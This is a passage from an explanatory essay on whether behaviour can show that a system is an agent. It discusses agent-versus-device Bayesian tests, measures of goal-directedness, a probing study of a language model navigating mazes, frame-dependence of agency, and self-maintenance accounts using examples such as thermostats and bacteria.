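| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | nearly 100,000 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 |

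The ratios follow from the log-probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report. The slow route to the blue balloon still counts strongly as an agent's behaviour, because few device rules would ever lead there. A simple reaction explains the path of the triangle that turns at walls, without supposing that it wants to avoid them.

In the random case, Orseau and colleagues report a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. This is less informative than it looks, because neither the agent nor the device description predicts the triangle's path well. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would predict the path about 20 times better than the device family does. The reported probability doesn't show this because the formula makes the probabilities of the two descriptions add up to 1.

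### What the comparison takes as given

The test starts from a system that someone has already picked out, and the observer must specify its inputs and outputs beforehand. In the maze, the observer also supplies the environment and the list of goals.

The starting probability of 1/2 matters most when the evidence is moderate. For the straight run to the magenta balloon, it leads to a probability of 0.999 that the triangle is an agent. An observer who thought that only one moving object in a thousand was an agent would end up at 0.49. That observer would still confidently conclude that the triangle is an agent if it took the slow route to the blue balloon, where the evidence is a hundred times stronger.

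More evidence doesn't help if the observer considers the wrong kind of agent. In one run, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, then switches to the green one. This overwhelmingly favors the agent description if the agent family includes agents that occasionally switch goals, but the device description if every agent has to keep one goal.

In a borderline case such as an ordinary thermostat, the probability that the system is an agent can be sensitive to which goals the observer considers possible. (The thermostat calculations in this section are illustrations and come from no source.) Suppose the thermostat heated after each of two cold readings and stayed off after each of eight warm ones. If the observer considers only the designer's reward as a possible goal, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.71. Adding two more possible goals, saving energy and heating as much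 as possible, lowers it to 0.46.

After 100 readings in the same proportions, the probability rises to 0.85. It rises only because these devices have one error rate for cold readings and another for warm ones, while the agents have a single error rate. If the observer instead lists the four possible device rules and gives them a single error rate too, the probability is about 0.4 and stays there however long the thermostat runs.

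A natural way to avoid hand-picked lists is to include every computable rule and give shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does. Orseau and colleagues consider this, but the devices would then include programs that plan. A planner combined with a goal is itself a device, and its description is only a fixed amount longer than the goal's. The agent description's probability can therefore never exceed the device description's by more than a constant factor.

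One proposed test penalises device descriptions for computing time, including time spent planning. Agent descriptions aren't penalised for planning, so the test may make everything look like an agent. The proposed correction is to double the penalty for the length of the goal, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large that correction should be.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether behaviour could separate agents from non-agents even in principle. They let the observer choose an environment as well as a goal. At each step the environment may register a "success", which the system doesn't see, and an optimal policy maximises the probability of at least one success. They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some environment and goal exactly when it makes no random choices. A rock that always stays put therefore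 follows the only optimal policy for some environment and goal, and so does a thermostat stuck on "heat".

The beliefs that go with such a goal can be odd. Since one success is enough, nothing the system does after a success matters. Under the best policy, the system therefore acts as if it hasn't succeeded yet, even when it probably has, like a castaway who keeps lighting fires on the assumption that nobody saw the earlier ones. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), uses the term "normative-epistemic states" for states that combine features of belief and desire in this way.

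The theorem shows that any deterministic system can be interpreted as an agent. This doesn't refute the test with agents and devices, which compares interpretations instead of looking for one. But it does mean that only the weights an observer gives to the interpretations can keep the rock from being classed as an agent.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

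A utility function doesn't predict much on its own, because a system may pursue it well or badly. So for every level of expected utility that some policy achieves, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. In an MDP, these are the policies π_β of an entropy-regularised planner, and the parameter β sets how reliably the planner picks good actions. The score of a system is

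max over β of E[ Σ (ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)) ],

where d is the decision that the system actually makes in state s, n is the number of options, and the sum is over decisions.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is −0.50. The average for a random guess is −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

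The score is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the utility. Multiplying the utility function by a positive or negative number doesn't change the score, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a negative score for such a mouse if one wants to distinguish it from a mouse that goes to the cheese.

One test of the measure used a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the top row between start and goal is a cliff and wind sometimes pushes the agent towards it. As policies became more random, the score fell towards zero. A policy that acted at random one time in ten scored 2.4 for the grid's real reward, but 26.1 when a neural network was used to find the utility function that best predicted it. A likely reason for the difference is that the entropy-regularised planner rarely makes disastrous mistakes, whereas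 this policy makes them as often as harmless ones. The score therefore depends partly on whether a system makes the kind of mistakes the planner would make.

Easier tasks also tend to give lower scores, because success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to three, the score for an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four squares.

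The choice of variables makes an even bigger difference. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Leaving actions out of the utility doesn't solve the problem. Suppose utility depends only on how often the room is warm. With the numbers used throughout, the ordinary thermostat keeps the room warm 80% of the time in the long run, and so does one that flips a fair coin. Assuming that the ordinary thermostat wants warmth thus predicts its decisions no better than chance, and it scores 0. A thermostat stuck on "heat" does what a system that wanted only warmth would do, so it scores 0.69 per decision. Once the utility includes the cost of heating, the ordinary thermostat scores 0.69 too.

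The stuck thermostat gets a high score because the measure compares a goal only with random guessing. The rule "always heat" would predict its behavior just as well as the goal does. Orseau and colleagues' test includes such rules as competing explanations, which is an advantage for deciding whether something is an agent at all.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the later outcome. A system that aims at something next week therefore also appears to aim at something tomorrow. An observer can detect this without waiting a week, but can't tell from the score whether tomorrow's state is the system's end or only a means to it.

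How well a goal predicts a system's behaviour can change with its surroundings. For the program that ran right instead of looking for the coin, the goals of running right and reaching the coin both predict its behaviour while the coin is on the right, but only the first does once someone moves the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, to separate real goals from those that only fit familiar situations.

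### Separating the goal from ability and belief

A system may score low because it isn't pursuing a goal or because it can't achieve it. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues developed a measure for language models that tries to distinguish these two causes. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), Everitt's team estimates a model's abilities in controlled tasks, then calculates the best it could do on a larger task with those abilities and compares that with how well it actually does.

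A system may also fail because it is wrong about its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model saw a text map of a maze and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key, so the goal in the instructions didn't fully predict what it did. The researchers suspect it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

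A probe trained to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% on average were optimal in the reconstructed one. Many of the model's errors may therefore come from pursuing the goal with a poor map.

The evidence for this is still limited. Averaged over the maze sizes, 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze and 82.5% in the reconstructed one. By Dennett's standard, an observer would therefore usually predict its moves better by assuming that the model sees the maze correctly. Arghal and colleagues think that the reconstruction loses information by picking a single position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several possible positions, the reconstructed mazes matched more of the moves than the real ones did. But allowing more positions makes more moves count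 as optimal whatever the model believes, which explains part of the improvement. Altering the model's internal activity at one layer also didn't reliably change its moves, so it isn't clear that the model uses the map the probe finds.

Rajcic and Søgaard think no such refinement will produce an objective measure. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by offering different food, but there are always finer distinctions to test. They conclude that a measurement describes how well a formal model fits a system and can't reveal a property of the system itself.

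They also doubt that looking inside would help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside, because a classifier can miss information that the weights contain. These weights must have contained it, since running a network on a few examples would show which task it had learned.

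The argument about the mouse is stronger, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Because goals can be distinguished ever more finely, an observer can't determine a goal in every detail, but can still find out that the mouse is after food and the stone isn't.

### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues extend this kind of doubt from goals to agency as a whole. They adapt an account by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009), which they divide into four conditions. A system must meet all four to be an agent, and for each one they name something an observer has to choose first:

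| Condition | Requirement | Prior choice |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary |
| Source of action | The system itself produces its actions | Which causal variables to consider |
| Normativity | Goals or norms regulate what it does | What counts as a meaningful goal |
| Adaptivity | It adjusts its outputs to its inputs in light of those goals | Which changes count as adaptation |

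Together, the four choices make up a reference frame. For individuality, Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can be part of how they act and observe or an object in their hand. Abel and colleagues also rely on Jiang's result that values and optimal policies change with the boundary between agent and environment.

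The second condition is meant to distinguish a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The wall moves, but the energy and the decision came from outside it. Kenton and colleagues' method can make such distinctions precisely, though its answer depends on which variables the causal model includes.

Normativity is difficult to test because goals can be attributed to too many systems. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of doing so. A rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle.

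Whether a system is adaptive also depends on which changes count. A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it always responds to the same reading in the same way. It is therefore adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if its rule must change. Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" concludes that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, and it calls the choices in a frame arbitrary. It describes its argument as philosophical and leaves a formal definition of a reference frame, and a proof that agency depends on one, for later work.

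### Whether a relative choice has to be arbitrary

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where relative quantities aren't arbitrary. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both speeds are equally correct, a simple rule converts one into the other, and observers in both frames agree on whether she reaches the next carriage.

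Frames for agency have no such conversion rule yet, and without a formal definition it is hard to work out which facts hold in all of them. Earlier results suggest that some do. In Jiang's examples, moving the boundary doesn't change a fixed policy's average return, though it may change whether the policy is optimal. A general theory of frames would have to identify which facts about agents don't depend on the frame.

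Abel and colleagues' claims also allow for some systems to be agents in every plausible frame, and others in none. They say that some systems have two plausible sets of causal variables that give different answers about the source of action, and that many systems count as adaptive in one frame but not in another. For example, a rock that stays put after every history doesn't adjust its outputs to its inputs, whatever one counts as adaptation. An observer can make it count as adaptive only by changing the interface, such as by adding kicks to its observations.

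They could reply that the choice of frame now depends on what counts as "plausible", which needs a principle of its own. That is correct, and they list the choice of such principles as an open problem. But a principle can depend on a purpose without being arbitrary. If the purpose is prediction, one frame can be better than another as a matter of fact. They themselves suggest that one could develop Dennett's stance into a rule for selecting frames by their predictive or explanatory power.

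This would settle the clearest cases, such as the triangle that runs in circles, where no reasonable starting probability would change the answer. It would leave others open, such as the thermostat whose probability of being an agent stays near 0.4. The choice between two frames that predict equally well can fairly be called arbitrary, but Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary in general, which their argument doesn't establish.

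### Systems that maintain themselves

On the most serious alternative view, an observer doesn't have to supply the boundary and the norms. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde hold that an agent is an organisation that maintains itself, partly by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. Alvaro Moreno (2018) and Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also connect agency to self-maintenance.

A bacterium is the standard kind of example of a system whose boundary, source of action and norm all come from the same process. Its chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The bacterium is therefore constantly making its own boundary, and nobody else has to decide where it ends. The reactions stop without a supply of energy, so sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, however an observer finds it useful to describe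 them. When the bacterium swims towards sugar, it uses its own energy to change its surroundings in a way that helps it survive.

This also explains why a thermostat seems a doubtful case of an agent. The norm that it should warm the room belongs to its owner, who gets cold if it fails, while the thermostat continues to exist as before.

Much of Abel and colleagues' argument does not apply to the self-maintenance account. They borrow its conditions for agency without the process that is supposed to produce them, and treat agency as a property of an input-output system. They then infer that norms depend on a frame because any behaviour is compatible with a reward of zero. On the self-maintenance account, a biologist can identify an organism's norms by investigating what it needs to continue existing, for example by withholding sugar, rather than by inferring them from its behaviour.

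A test that required only self-maintenance would count too many systems as agents. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, and so helps keep itself burning, but it does nothing different when the wax runs low. Requiring a system to regulate its exchanges with its environment excludes the flame, but we must then decide how much regulation is enough, since many systems fall between a flame and a bacterium.

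The self-maintenance account also leaves some choices about boundaries. A person depends on gut bacteria that maintain themselves, so both the person and each bacterium may count as agents. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so stinging makes sense as defence of the colony rather than as self-maintenance by the bee. One then has to decide whether the agent is the colony, the bee or both. People also go on hunger strike for causes they value more than their lives, so self-maintenance may not explain all the norms organisms have now, even if it explains how they came to have norms.

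Even for the bacterium, the account provides less than reinforcement learning's definition requires. Survival separates outcomes in which the bacterium lives from those in which it dies, but a reward function also has to rank the many ways of staying alive. The membrane shows roughly where signals enter and leave, but not whether an action is one turn of a flagellum or a whole swim towards food, so an observer would still have to choose the observation and action spaces.

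By this standard, a thermostat, DQN and a language model aren't agents, however well a goal predicts what they do. All three depend on people to build, power and repair them, and none produces its own boundary. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger regulates one condition of its own operation, but it doesn't make or repair its parts. An AI system that earned money and rented its own servers would come closer, because it would have to do something to keep running and could fail.

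Whether this is a reason to reject the account depends on what we use the word "agent" for. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a belief as anything in a system that represents how the world is, and a desire as anything in it that represents a state to be brought about or ranks the possible states. It finds good reasons to think that many AI systems have both, and neither definition mentions survival. Someone playing Go against AlphaGo should expect it to try to win, whether or not it maintains itself. But self-maintenance does matter to whether losing is bad for AlphaGo. On the self-maintenance account it isn't, because the program will be in the same condition whether it wins or loses.
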